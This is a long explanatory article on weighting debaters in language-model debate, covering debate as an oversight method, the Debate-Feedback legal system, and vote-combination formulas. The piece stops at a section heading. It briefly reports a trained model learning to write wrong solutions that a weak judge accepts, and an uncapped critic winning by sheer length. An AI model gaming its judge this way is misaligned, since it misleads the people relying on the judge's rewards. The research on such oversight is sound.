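# Weighting debaters by reliability in language-model debate, and the risk of depending on one debater

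## Debaters, a judge and an assistant that scores arguments

Multi-agent debate is a way of answering a question by having several language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, argue about it. These models are called debaters. A judge, which is often another model but can be a person, reads the debate or a summary of it and gives the final verdict. Some systems add an assistant model, which scores each debater's argument to help the judge decide how far to trust it but doesn't give a verdict itself.

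Designers add these scores so that good arguments count for more than bad ones. If the scores are wrong, the verdict may follow one debater more closely than that debater's accuracy justifies. How serious this risk is depends on the kind of debate and on how the scores are used to reach the verdict.

### Two practices called debate

Researchers use the word "debate" for two different things. The older one is a method of oversight. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it for future AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check directly. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which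 Irving and colleagues treat as something to test.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the idea with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, without comparing all the beaches and temperatures. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

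Later experiments mostly used a weaker language model as the judge, with mixed results. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single model argue for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of newer models on code and logic puzzles, with one model proposing a solution and another criticising it. Debate helped in three pairings, and in those three the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

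People may be better judges than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known technologies. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Among model judges given no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

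Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems while a weaker judge assigned the rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. But they had to cap the critic's length, because an uncapped critic won nearly every time by writing more.

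The other practice aims at better answers and needs no judge. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which several copies of a model answer a question separately, with no side to defend. Each copy then reads the others' answers and writes a new one, and this repeats for a few rounds, usually until the copies agree. With three copies of a ChatGPT model and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems was 81.8%, against 67.0% for one copy and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. On school mathematics, accuracy was 85%, against 81% for a majority vote, a difference within the margin of error.

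Later comparisons have been less favorable to debate. Choi and colleagues concluded in 2025 that majority voting alone accounts for most of the gains credited to this sort of debate, as quoted in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026). In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues ran three newer small models and found that debate gained about one percentage point over an initial vote with two of them, and less with the third.

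Systems that score their debaters borrow from both practices. They may have several debaters who revise their answers, and also a judge who takes no part in the argument. What a score can mean still depends on whether debaters are assigned sides or give their own answers. If a coin toss assigns the two sides, a debater argues for the right answer half the time, however able it is. Its past record may show that it is persuasive, but not that its side is true, so a useful score has to be based on the current argument. If debaters give their own answers, a debater's good record is evidence that its current answer is right.

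### One round, from opening argument to verdict

Suppose the question is whether a contract lets a company transfer its rights to another firm without asking permission. Three debaters, A, B and C, each write an opening argument that gives an answer and reasons. A answers yes and cites a clause, while B and C answer no.

Each debater then reads the other arguments and replies to them. A debater arguing for its own answer may change its answer at this point, while one with an assigned side has to keep defending it. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time because earlier work had found that judges can favour the debater who speaks second.

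Next, a model may summarise the exchange. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 papers, found a summariser in 21.9% of systems. A summary saves the judge a lot of reading, but if it omits the exception that B found in the contract and the judge sees nothing else, B's best point cannot affect the verdict.

The assistant model now scores the debaters. It can also score them before the summary. *Debate-Feedback* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses that order in a system that predicts court rulings with a specially trained assistant. The order matters because an assistant that scores the summary is partly scoring the summariser.

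The scores measure widely different things. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), a fact-checking system, the score combines the share of a debater's statements that follow from the documents it retrieved with how closely its answer addresses the question. To measure the second, a model writes questions that the answer might be answering, and the system checks how similar they are to the original. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) had GPT-5-mini mark each argument from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, including factual grounding, clarity and the handling of counterarguments, for a total of up to 40 points. They call the scoring model a judge, but its job is closer to an assistant's because a fixed rule turns its marks into an answer.

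Finally, a judge model reads the arguments and scores and reaches a verdict, or a formula combines them into one. Many systems then repeat the whole process for another round or two.

In their survey, Motger and colleagues divided the papers they had collected by July 2025 into 151 distinct systems. A judge gives the final answer in 39.1% of them. Only 97 systems spelled out the rule that produces the answer, and of these, 46.4% take a plain majority and 5.2% (five systems) use a weighted vote. The 39.1% and the 5.2% have different bases, so they can't be compared directly. The 5.2% probably also understates how often reliability scores matter, since a judge who reads scores next to the arguments is not holding a weighted vote.

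### Score, weight and influence

An equal vote, in which every debater has the same weight, ignores whatever the designer knows about which debaters tend to be right. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that if debaters err independently and the designer knows how accurate each one is, the best possible rule is a weighted vote with weights that depend on accuracy. If all the debaters are equally accurate, that rule is the same as an equal vote. Weighting can therefore only help when debaters differ in accuracy and the designer has a reasonably good way of knowing by how much.

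Reliability scores, weights and influence are easy to confuse. A reliability score is a number meant to express how much to trust a debater's argument or answer. A debater's weight is the share its answer receives in the rule that produces the verdict, and the weights add up to 1. A debater's influence is how much the verdict changes when someone alters or removes its contribution.

The debater with the largest weight can have no influence on the verdict. Suppose the assistant gives A's argument a score of 0.9 and B's and C's 0.6 each. Dividing each score by the total of 2.1 produces weights of about 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29. If A answers yes and B and C answer no, "no" wins by 0.57 to 0.43. The verdict would still be no if A were removed or switched sides. If B and C disagreed with each other, A's answer would decide the verdict.

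A debater's influence also depends on the rule for combining scores. Bilgin and colleagues average the scores of the debaters who support each answer. Under that rule, "yes" would win this debate by 0.9 to 0.6, even though only A supports it.

When a judge model decides the debate, there may be no explicit weights to inspect. The scores are recorded, but to find out how the judge used them, someone has to rerun it with one argument removed or changed. Batra and colleagues ran a similar test on debaters. They took a debater whose peers disagreed with it, deleted the peers' messages or reduced them to just the answers, and measured how far the debater's preference shifted between its own answer and theirs. The peers' reasoning influenced the debater more than their answers did.

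A score can also be wrong in itself. One test is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. About 80% of arguments scored 0.8 should support the correct answer. Calibration only applies to scores that are probabilities. A score of 32 out of 40 for qualities such as clarity and grounding does not mean an argument has an 80% chance of being right, and someone would have to check against known answers how often arguments with that score are right. Calibration is also not enough to tell debaters apart. If a group of debaters is right 73% of the time overall, an assistant that gives every argument 0.73 is perfectly calibrated on average but gives no information about which debaters are more reliable.

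### Three debaters and a yes/no question

Weighting has to beat an equal vote. Suppose A is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, and B and C are each right 70% of the time. Assume for now that their errors are independent. An equal vote gives the right verdict whenever at least two of them are right.

| Who is right | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.392 |
| A and B only | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.168 |
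| A and C only | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168 |
| B and C only | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098 |
| At least two | 0.826 |

The equal vote is right 82.6% of the time, against 80% for following A alone. The two methods differ only when B and C both disagree with A. B and C are right and A is wrong in 9.8% of cases, and the reverse happens in 7.2% (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3), which accounts for the 2.6-point difference. So a scoring system that correctly ranks A as the best debater makes the verdicts worse if it then gives A all the weight.

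Following A is more accurate than the equal vote when A's accuracy is above about 84.5%. If A were right 90% of the time, for example, the equal vote would reach only 86.8%. But if the assistant estimated A's accuracy at 90% when it was really 80%, the designer would seem to have good reason to follow A, even though the equal vote would be more accurate.

These figures depend considerably on the assumption that the debaters are independent. If C always gave the same answer as B, the two would outvote A whenever they disagreed with it, and the equal vote would be right only 70% of the time, which is worse than A alone. Real debaters are often copies of one model, and they read each other's arguments before they vote. Batra and colleagues estimated that three copies were worth roughly one independent opinion after repeated rounds of debate. Unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage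 points more common after debate than when the same copies reconsidered the question for as many rounds without seeing each other's messages.

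## A trained assistant that rates each side in legal cases

Debate-Feedback, the system that Chen and colleagues built to predict court rulings, has all the parts introduced so far, plus a smoothing rule that averages each new verdict with the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues credit this rule with keeping the judge from relying too heavily on one debater. Their experiments give some evidence that smoothing helps, but don't show that it prevents this over-reliance.

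### From first prediction to final verdict

The main task is to predict from a description of a case whether the plaintiff or the defendant won. The judge's prediction is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 can stand for a certain win for the plaintiff. The published pseudocode has these steps:

1. The judge reads the case alone and makes a first prediction, O_0.
2. Two debaters with opposite positions each read the case and write an opening argument.
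3. Each debater reads the other's opening and writes a reply.
4. The assistant gives each reply a reliability score between 0 and 1.
5. The judge model writes a summary from the openings, the replies and the scores.
6. A gate checks whether the scores are high enough. If they are, the judge reads the case and the summary and makes a new prediction, P_i. The system then updates its running verdict: O_i = (1 − T) × O_(i−1) + T × P_i.
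7. If the scores fail the gate, the system throws away the running verdict and replaces it with a prediction from the case alone.

Steps 2 to 7 repeat for a chosen number of rounds, and the last running verdict becomes the final verdict. T sets how much the newest prediction counts. In the main experiments, T was 0.5, so each new prediction counted as much as everything before it.

The judge receives the scores as text. No step multiplies a debater's argument or answer by its score, so the debaters have no explicit weights. Chen and colleagues print a sample case from the 1860s about a trunk that an express company lost between Nashville and Chicago. The assistant gives the three debaters scores of 0.75, 0.8 and 0.45. The system inserts these scores into the judge's prompt after a summary of the debate, and the judge replies "Plaintiff wins". A judge could ignore the 0.45 or dismiss the third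 debater entirely because of it, and the sample doesn't show whether this judge did either.

The smoothing rule averages the judge's verdicts over rounds, without considering individual debaters. Any imbalance between the debaters is already part of each verdict. The formula therefore treats a round in which one debater accounts for 90% of the judge's shift the same as one in which both debaters mattered equally. Smoothing the scores or the weights themselves would be a different method.

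In the pseudocode, each round starts the debate over. The debaters write their openings from the case alone, and only the running verdict carries over to the next round. If the models always gave the same output for the same input, every round would end in the same prediction, and extra rounds would only move the running verdict closer to it.

### How the assistant learns to score

To train the assistant, Chen and colleagues first ran the system many times without it, on cases with known outcomes. Each training example combines the background of a case with one debater's opinion, and its label depends on how the debater's position compares with the court's ruling.

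They write this label as "Ground_truth XOR Debater's position", which is the wrong way round if read literally. XOR, or "exclusive or", is a logical operation that gives 1 when two values differ and 0 when they match. With 1 for the plaintiff and 0 for the defendant, the labels would be:

| Court ruled for | Debater argued for | Literal XOR | Label needed for a reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
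| Plaintiff | Plaintiff | 0 | 1 |
| Plaintiff | Defendant | 1 | 0 |
| Defendant | Plaintiff | 1 | 0 |
| Defendant | Defendant | 0 | 1 |

An assistant trained on the literal labels would give its highest scores to debaters on the losing side. Chen and colleagues probably meant only to compare the two values, since they call the output "reliability" and let a debate count when it is high. They note that ⊕ doesn't mean XOR in their pseudocode, but there the symbol joins pieces of text and has nothing to do with the labels. Other notation is loose too, such as T, which the pseudocode lists as a whole number but the text puts between 0 and 1. Anyone repeating the work should check the labels in the paper's released code.

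Even with the labels the right way round, the assistant is trained to rate debaters by whether their side won rather than by the quality of their arguments, so a weak argument for the winning side gets a 1 and an excellent argument for the losing side gets a 0. The easiest way for the assistant to do well is to predict who won the case and check which side the debater is on. That makes it something like a second judge specially trained in court outcomes. Its advice may well be useful, but if it improves the verdicts, the reason could be that it has learned how courts tend to rule. One could test this by having the assistant predict the rulings by itself and comparing its accuracy with the whole system's. Chen and colleagues don't report such a test, name the model behind the assistant, or describe how they kept its training cases apart from the test cases.

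The sample case gives some reason to doubt that the scores work as probabilities. All three debaters favour the plaintiff, so either all of them are right or all of them are wrong. Yet one gets 0.8 and another 0.45. If these were probabilities, 0.8 would mean the plaintiff will probably win and 0.45 would mean the plaintiff will probably lose. The scores must depend on something in the wording or content of the statements, and one example can't show whether that dependence is useful. Some of the difference may also be noise.

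### An undefined gate and a different sample

The gate appears in the pseudocode as "Threshold(v)", where v is the pair of scores. Chen and colleagues don't give the threshold or say whether it applies to both scores, just one, or their average. The choice matters because when two debaters take opposite sides, exactly one is on the winning side, so well-calibrated scores should add up to 1. If the plaintiff's debater gets 0.7, the defendant's should get 0.3. A rule that requires both scores to be above 0.5 would then reject every debate, and a rule based on the average couldn't distinguish between debates, because the average would always be 0.5. The gate makes the most sense if it applies to the higher score, with a threshold such as 0.7. But then a debate counts only when the assistant's scores already favor one side fairly clearly.

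The sample also differs from the pseudocode. It has three debaters instead of two, and a single round. The prompt asks the debaters to predict the ruling instead of assigning them sides, and after reading another expert's opinion they may support it or argue against it. The assistant scores a summary of each debater's statement, while in the pseudocode it scores the reply itself. The sample also doesn't show a gate or any averaging.

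The biggest difference is that the debaters have no assigned sides. All three can therefore agree, as they do here, and the judge never reads a case for the defendant.

Chen and colleagues also don't state how many rounds produced their main results. Their appendix recommends two to four debaters and two or three rounds, based on tests without the assistant. With one round and T = 0.5, the final verdict is halfway between the judge's first prediction and its prediction after the debate.

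### What smoothing does to a bad round

Suppose the judge's first prediction is 0.50, so it has no view either way. Two rounds of debate then produce predictions of 0.80, in favour of the plaintiff. In the third round something goes wrong and the judge predicts 0.20. With T = 0.5 and every round passing the gate, the running verdict develops like this:

| Round | New prediction | Running verdict |
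|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.725 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.4625 |

The final verdict goes to the defendant, although two of the three debate rounds clearly favoured the plaintiff. The smoothing rule gives the last round half of the total weight, the second round a quarter, and the first round and the first prediction an eighth each. A plain average of the three rounds would have been 0.60. If the round that went against the plaintiff had come first instead of last, the smoothed result would have been 0.6875 and the plaintiff would have won.

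A smaller T would help in this example, because any value below about 0.38 keeps the verdict with the plaintiff. However, a debate that correctly changes the judge's mind would also need more rounds to take effect.

Failing the gate in the last round does even more damage. If the third round's scores are too low to pass, the system discards the running verdict of 0.725, including the results of both good debates, and goes back to the judge's reading of the case alone, which is 0.50 if the judge repeats its first answer. If the first prediction had been 0.40, the running verdict would have reached 0.70 after two rounds, and the failed gate would have turned a win for the plaintiff into a win for the defendant. A round that the assistant considers uninformative should arguably leave the verdict unchanged.

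Smoothing is weakest against the problem that matters most here, a debater who misleads the judge in every round. Suppose the judge starts at 0.80, correctly favouring the plaintiff, and the defendant's debater then persuades it to give a rating of 0.20 in every round. The running verdict falls to 0.50, then 0.35, then 0.275. Smoothing delays the wrong verdict by one round but doesn't prevent it, because averaging reduces errors that vary between rounds, and this error is the same in each one.

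All of this assumes that the judge gives a probability. In the sample, it is told to output only "Plaintiff wins" or "Defendant wins", and Chen and colleagues don't explain how a label becomes a number that can be averaged. If the system counts the labels as 1 and 0, smoothing with T = 0.5 has very little effect. The last round decides the verdict unless the first prediction and all the earlier rounds went the other way, in which case the result is exactly 0.5 and the outcome depends on how the system breaks ties.

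### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested the system on two datasets. CaseLaw contains court cases in English, and the task is to predict which party won. CAIL18 contains Chinese criminal cases, and the task is to pick the one or more articles of law that apply. They compared the system with ways of prompting a single model, including step-by-step reasoning and Reflexion, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers. The comparison used 12,000 cases from CaseLaw and 3,000 from CAIL18.

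| Method | Accuracy on CaseLaw | Accuracy on CAIL18 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Reflexion | 64.5% | 31.8% |
| Debate-Feedback without assistant | 66.2% | 41.9% |
| Debate-Feedback with assistant | 67.1% | 44.8% |

Most of the improvement occurs without the assistant, which adds 0.9 percentage points on CaseLaw and 2.9 on CAIL18. If we treat the versions with and without the assistant as independent runs, chance could explain the CaseLaw gain (the 95% margin is about 1.2 points) but probably not the CAIL18 gain (about 2.5 points). Both versions presumably ran on the same cases, so counting the cases on which they disagreed would allow a more precise test, but the paper doesn't report that count.

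The larger gain is harder to interpret. The pseudocode and training labels are for questions with two possible answers, but this task involves choosing among many articles of law. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they adapted either. The assistant raised the CAIL18 F1 score, which here weights rare and common articles equally, only from 16.1% to 16.3%, so it may have helped mostly with the common articles.

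It is unclear which model produced these numbers. Chen and colleagues write that they used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for this comparison. In a separate comparison with specialised legal models, they write that every judge and debater was the larger GPT-4o. Debate-Feedback's accuracies in that comparison are 66% and 67% on CaseLaw and 42% and 45% on CAIL18, which match these numbers after rounding. Either the two models performed almost identically on both datasets, or Chen and colleagues reported one set of results twice under different model names.

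The comparison with and without the assistant can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the gate, because removing the assistant removes both. It also leaves out the most obvious alternative, a majority vote among several answers from the same model using similar compute. This is a serious omission because other researchers have traced much of the benefit of debate to voting.

Chen and colleagues tested smoothing separately on 3,000 CaseLaw cases, counting how often the debate corrected a wrong first prediction and how often it made a correct one wrong.

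| | Wrong first predictions corrected | Right first predictions spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without smoothing | 102 | 115 | 62.8% |
| With smoothing | 93 | 11 | 65.7% |

The debate slightly lowered accuracy from the first predictions without smoothing, but raised it by about 2.7 points with smoothing. This is the paper's best evidence for any single part of the system, and smoothing's effect is larger than the assistant's on the same kind of case.

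The effect is strangely one-sided, though. Smoothing removed 104 of 115 harmful changes but only 9 of 102 helpful ones, and the formula has no information about which changes are right. The result could be real if the judge was more confident in its correct first predictions, or if good arguments persuaded it in every round and bad ones only occasionally. A tie-breaking rule that favours one party could produce the same pattern if changes in that party's favour happened to be right more often. The judge's predictions in each round would help distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report only the totals. They also don't state how many rounds they ran or whether the assistant was switched on.

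This test counted changed verdicts but didn't measure how much any one debater influenced them, so it doesn't support their conclusion that smoothing "helps models avoid relying too heavily on the influence of a certain debater". To show lower dependence, they would have had to compare each debater's influence with and without smoothing. They list as a limitation that they didn't study the separate contributions of smoothing and the assistant in depth. A basic version of that study would run the same cases with both parts, with each one alone, and with neither.

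### Later legal systems

The most direct follow-up covers only part of the system. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, compared their own method with Debate-Feedback on criminal cases. They describe Debate-Feedback as a round-table debate and mention neither a trained assistant nor smoothing. Their version of Debate-Feedback made eight model calls per case, which would fit a single round with three debaters: a first prediction, three openings, three replies and a verdict.

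Its behaviour changed drastically with the underlying model. On 3,412 real judgments from South Korean courts, the two kinds of error were:

| Model | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 42.95% | 5.34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.69% | 70.72% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 37.01% | 50.74% |

The same debate procedure thus leaned towards conviction with one small model and towards acquittal with another. With two stronger models, debate convicted a smaller share of innocent defendants than a single model reasoning through the case in stages did (54.9% rather than 59.7% with GPT-4.1 mini, and 68.4% rather than 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash). Jeong and Lee don't give the share of guilty defendants acquitted for these two models, so debate may have made them more lenient rather than more accurate.

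The comparison may also be unfair to Debate-Feedback. Jeong and Lee ran every system at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word. They note that the debaters in Debate-Feedback receive identical prompts and differ only through random sampling. Temperature 0 removes that randomness, so their three debaters probably opened with nearly the same argument.

Their own system replaces the round table with one debater, a defence lawyer who challenges the judge at each stage of the legal analysis. In one of their tests, the verdict came to depend on that single debater. A judge specially trained on criminal cases acquitted 2.4% of guilty defendants in one dataset when it worked alone, and 99.6% when the defence lawyer was added. The judge had already learned to look for signs of innocence, and Jeong and Lee think the lawyer amplified this tendency. The same lawyer worked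 far better with an untrained judge, so the danger of a one-sided debater depends a good deal on the judge.

In work relevant to both the rounds and the gate, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026, *L-MAD*) had models debate yes/no questions about the Japanese Civil Code. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy tended to fall as the number of rounds increased from one to five, while adding debaters helped a little. In one example, all three debaters gave the right answer in the first round, but in the second, one raised a mistaken objection about the wording of the law and the other two followed it to the wrong answer. If a judge had started with the right answer and then agreed with the debaters in each round, smoothing with T = 0.5 would have left the judge at exactly 0.5, which is better than a wrong answer but doesn't settle the question.

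Nguyen and colleagues also found that agreement among votes might serve as a gate without a trained assistant. With mid-sized models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes 48%, no better than chance. They suggest sending split cases to a human expert, which seems a safer response to a failed gate than going back to a prediction made before the debate. But 70% accuracy is hardly enough to automate the unanimous cases.

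The judge may matter more than the assistant. Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026), in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, added a judge to a debate about contracts, and accuracy rose in all three set-ups compared with the debaters alone. But in one set of runs on contract questions by Bilgin and colleagues, a single model was right 83.4% of the time, while the debates they compared it with, including one decided by a judge, were right 80% to 81% of the time.

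A designer can tell the judge how to interpret the debaters instead of scoring them. In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026), the judge's prompt states that the plaintiff always argues yes and the defendant always argues no, and instructs the judge to treat these "as positions, not facts". This gives the judge a reason not to mistake an assigned position for evidence, but it doesn't indicate which argument is better.

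A judge without that help can be swayed by an advocate's skill. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed and had models of different ability argue each side. Across the judge models they tested, the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. These cases have no agreed right answer, so the stronger advocate's wins weren't necessarily mistakes. But an advantage from ability is likely to appear in every round, so averaging over rounds wouldn't remove it.

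Scores can also affect a case before the judge reads anything. In *ASP2LJ* (2025), each lawyer model's argument gets a score out of 15 for its use of the law, its logic and its analysis of the case. The lawyer revises the argument three times in response to feedback and submits the version with the highest score. The scores therefore determine which version of each argument the judge sees, but they don't directly determine which lawyer wins.

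## How scores become influence over the verdict

Debate-Feedback passes its scores to the judge as text, which makes it hard to tell how much each score counts. If a system combines the debaters' answers with a formula, anyone can calculate a score's effect on the verdict. Such formulas also help assess judge models, because they show how far a given score should move a verdict.

### Three rules for combining answers

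The system first has to turn the scores into weights. In the contract example, dividing the scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 by their total let B and C outvote A. Some methods exaggerate the differences between scores before dividing. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a model of how language models divide their attention among sources, by raising each source's score to a power. Squaring the same scores in the contract example reverses the verdict, because A's 0.81 is more than the 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 of B and C combined.

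Three common rules then combine the weights with the answers. Here w is a debater's weight and q is the probability it gives to "yes".

| Rule | Formula | "Yes" wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | S = sum of w × x, where x is 1 for a yes and −1 for a no | S > 0 |
| Weighted average of probabilities | P = sum of w × q | P > 0.5 |
| Weighted average of log-odds | L = sum of w × ln(q / (1 − q)), then P = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) | P > 0.5 |

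The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are 0 when the probability that the answer is right is 50%, and they grow without limit as that probability approaches 100%.

The rules can disagree about the same debate. Suppose B and C each give "yes" a probability of 30%, and A is either fairly sure or almost certain of it. With the original weights of 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29, the results are:

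| Rule | A gives "yes" 95% | A gives "yes" 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | No, by 0.57 to 0.43 | No, by 0.57 to 0.43 |
| Weighted average of probabilities | Yes, at 58% | Yes, at 60% |
| Weighted average of log-odds | Yes, at 69% | Yes, at 92% |

In a vote, a debater's confidence has no effect. When the system averages probabilities, a debater can never move the result by more than its weight, however sure it is. Averaging log-odds has no such limit, so a debater can gain influence just by stating a more extreme probability. A debater that states exactly 0% or 100% decides the verdict however small its weight, unless another debater is equally certain of the opposite.

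Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, compared averaging probabilities with averaging log-odds on forecasts of real events by 70 language-model forecasters. They formed 1,121 pairs of forecasters that were each weaker than the best one in their comparison group. They fitted the weights on about half of the questions and tested them on the rest. With fitted weights, averaging probabilities matched or beat the best forecaster for 28.1% of the pairs, and averaging log-odds did so for 7.5%. With equal weights, the figures were 6.2% and 4.6%. The fitted weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low, which may explain some of the advantage. The forecasters didn't debate each other, so the result may not carry over to debaters who have read each other's arguments.

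### The best weights for independent debaters

For plain yes/no answers and known accuracies, the best weights can be worked out directly. Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the three accuracies, and suppose that A answers yes while B and C answer no. If the right answer is yes, the probability of this pattern is p_A × (1 − p_B) × (1 − p_C). If the right answer is no, it is (1 − p_A) × p_B × p_C. When both answers were equally likely beforehand, the better verdict is the one that makes the pattern more probable. Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives:

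ln(p_A / (1 − p_A)) − ln(p_B / (1 − p_B)) − ln(p_C / (1 − p_C))

Each debater's vote is weighted by ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds that the debater is right. "Yes" should win when the votes for it have more total weight than the votes for "no". These weights don't add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total doesn't change any verdict.

Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these conditions, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. Shapley and Grofman also derived the weights in 1984. Recent work on combining language models, including *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), also uses these weights.

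The result depends on several assumptions. The most restrictive is that the debaters err independently, which real debaters often don't.

It also assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone answers. If only 20% of such contracts allow a transfer without permission, the designer should add ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.386 to the total. This has the same effect as adding a fourth debater who is right 80% of the time and always answers no.

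One reliability score per debater is enough only if each debater is also equally accurate whichever answer is right. In Jeong and Lee's study of Korean criminal cases, the Qwen-2.5-7B debate was wrong for 42.95% of innocent defendants and 5.34% of guilty ones. A single debater with those error rates should have a weight of ln(0.9466 / 0.4295) = 0.79 when it answers "guilty" and ln(0.5705 / 0.0534) = 2.37 when it answers "innocent".

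The formula assumes two possible answers. With K answers and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight becomes ln(p × (K − 1) / (1 − p)), which follows from the version in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026). A debater who is right 40% of the time on questions with four options has a weight of 0.69, which is positive because guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

For yes/no questions, the weights rise slowly at first and then steeply:

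| Accuracy | Weight | Debaters at 70% that it can outvote alone |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.405 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.847 | 0 (a tie with one) |
| 80% | 1.386 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.735 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 2 |
| 95% | 2.944 | 3 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 5 |

A debater that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is right less often gets a negative weight, which *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes as reversing the debater's vote. Negative weights are useful in the language-model councils of *Counting Moves*, where an adversary can end up with a weight of about −1.4, so its support for an answer counts against that answer.

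One debater can dominate the verdict where the weights in the table rise steeply. A debater that is 90% accurate should outvote only two 70%-accurate debaters, but overestimating its accuracy as 99% lets it outvote five.

### A small error that gives A the verdict

In the earlier yes/no example, A (right 80% of the time) has a weight of 1.386, and B and C (70% each) have 0.847 each, or 1.695 together. B and C therefore outvote A when they agree, and A decides when they disagree. The best weighted vote gives the same verdicts as an equal vote and is right 82.6% of the time, so knowing the accuracies exactly would not improve the result here.

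If the designer overestimates A's accuracy by 5 points, at 85%, A's weight becomes 1.735. This is slightly more than B's and C's combined, so A decides every verdict alone. The accuracy of the verdicts then falls by 2.6 points, to A's own 80%.

A decides the verdict alone when its weight is at least the sum of the other two. Ai and colleagues give the same condition for any number of models, comparing one model's weight with the sum of all the others. For B and C at 70%, A's odds have to reach (0.7 / 0.3)² = 5.44, which corresponds to the accuracy of about 84.5% mentioned earlier. Any estimate of A's accuracy between 50% and 84.5% gives the right verdicts, so the designer could underestimate A by 25 points without harm. Underestimating B and C can also let A decide alone. If the estimate for A is correct but those for B and C are both 66%, their combined weight is only 1.327, which is less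 than A's.

Errors of this size are easy to make. If the designer tested A on 100 questions and knew the other accuracies exactly, A would get at least 85 right by luck about 13% of the time. Short records can cause larger errors, since a debater who gets ten out of ten right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. *Counting Moves* avoids infinite weights by treating accuracy as uncertain. If such a system starts by crediting each debater with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, a debater with ten out of ten gets a weight of ln(11 / 1) = 2.40.

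For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious rule that weights each debater by estimated accuracy minus 0.5. With A misjudged as 85%, the weights would be 0.35 for A and 0.20 each for B and C, so B and C would still outvote A. A would decide alone only if its estimate exceeded 90%. But this rule can't take full advantage of a debater who really is exceptional.

An assistant that favours one debater's style pushes the verdict towards that debater, but errors that pull every debater's estimated accuracy towards 50% push it towards an equal vote. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) considers judges who sometimes make mistakes when estimating experts' competence. A judge with competence j estimates the accuracy of an expert with true accuracy p as j × p + (1 − j) × (1 − p), which is closer to 50% than p is when j is between 0.5 and 1. An assistant with j = 0.8 would put A at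 68% and B and C at 62%. A's true accuracy would then have to be about 88% before A alone decided the verdict.

### Over-dependence and justified reliance

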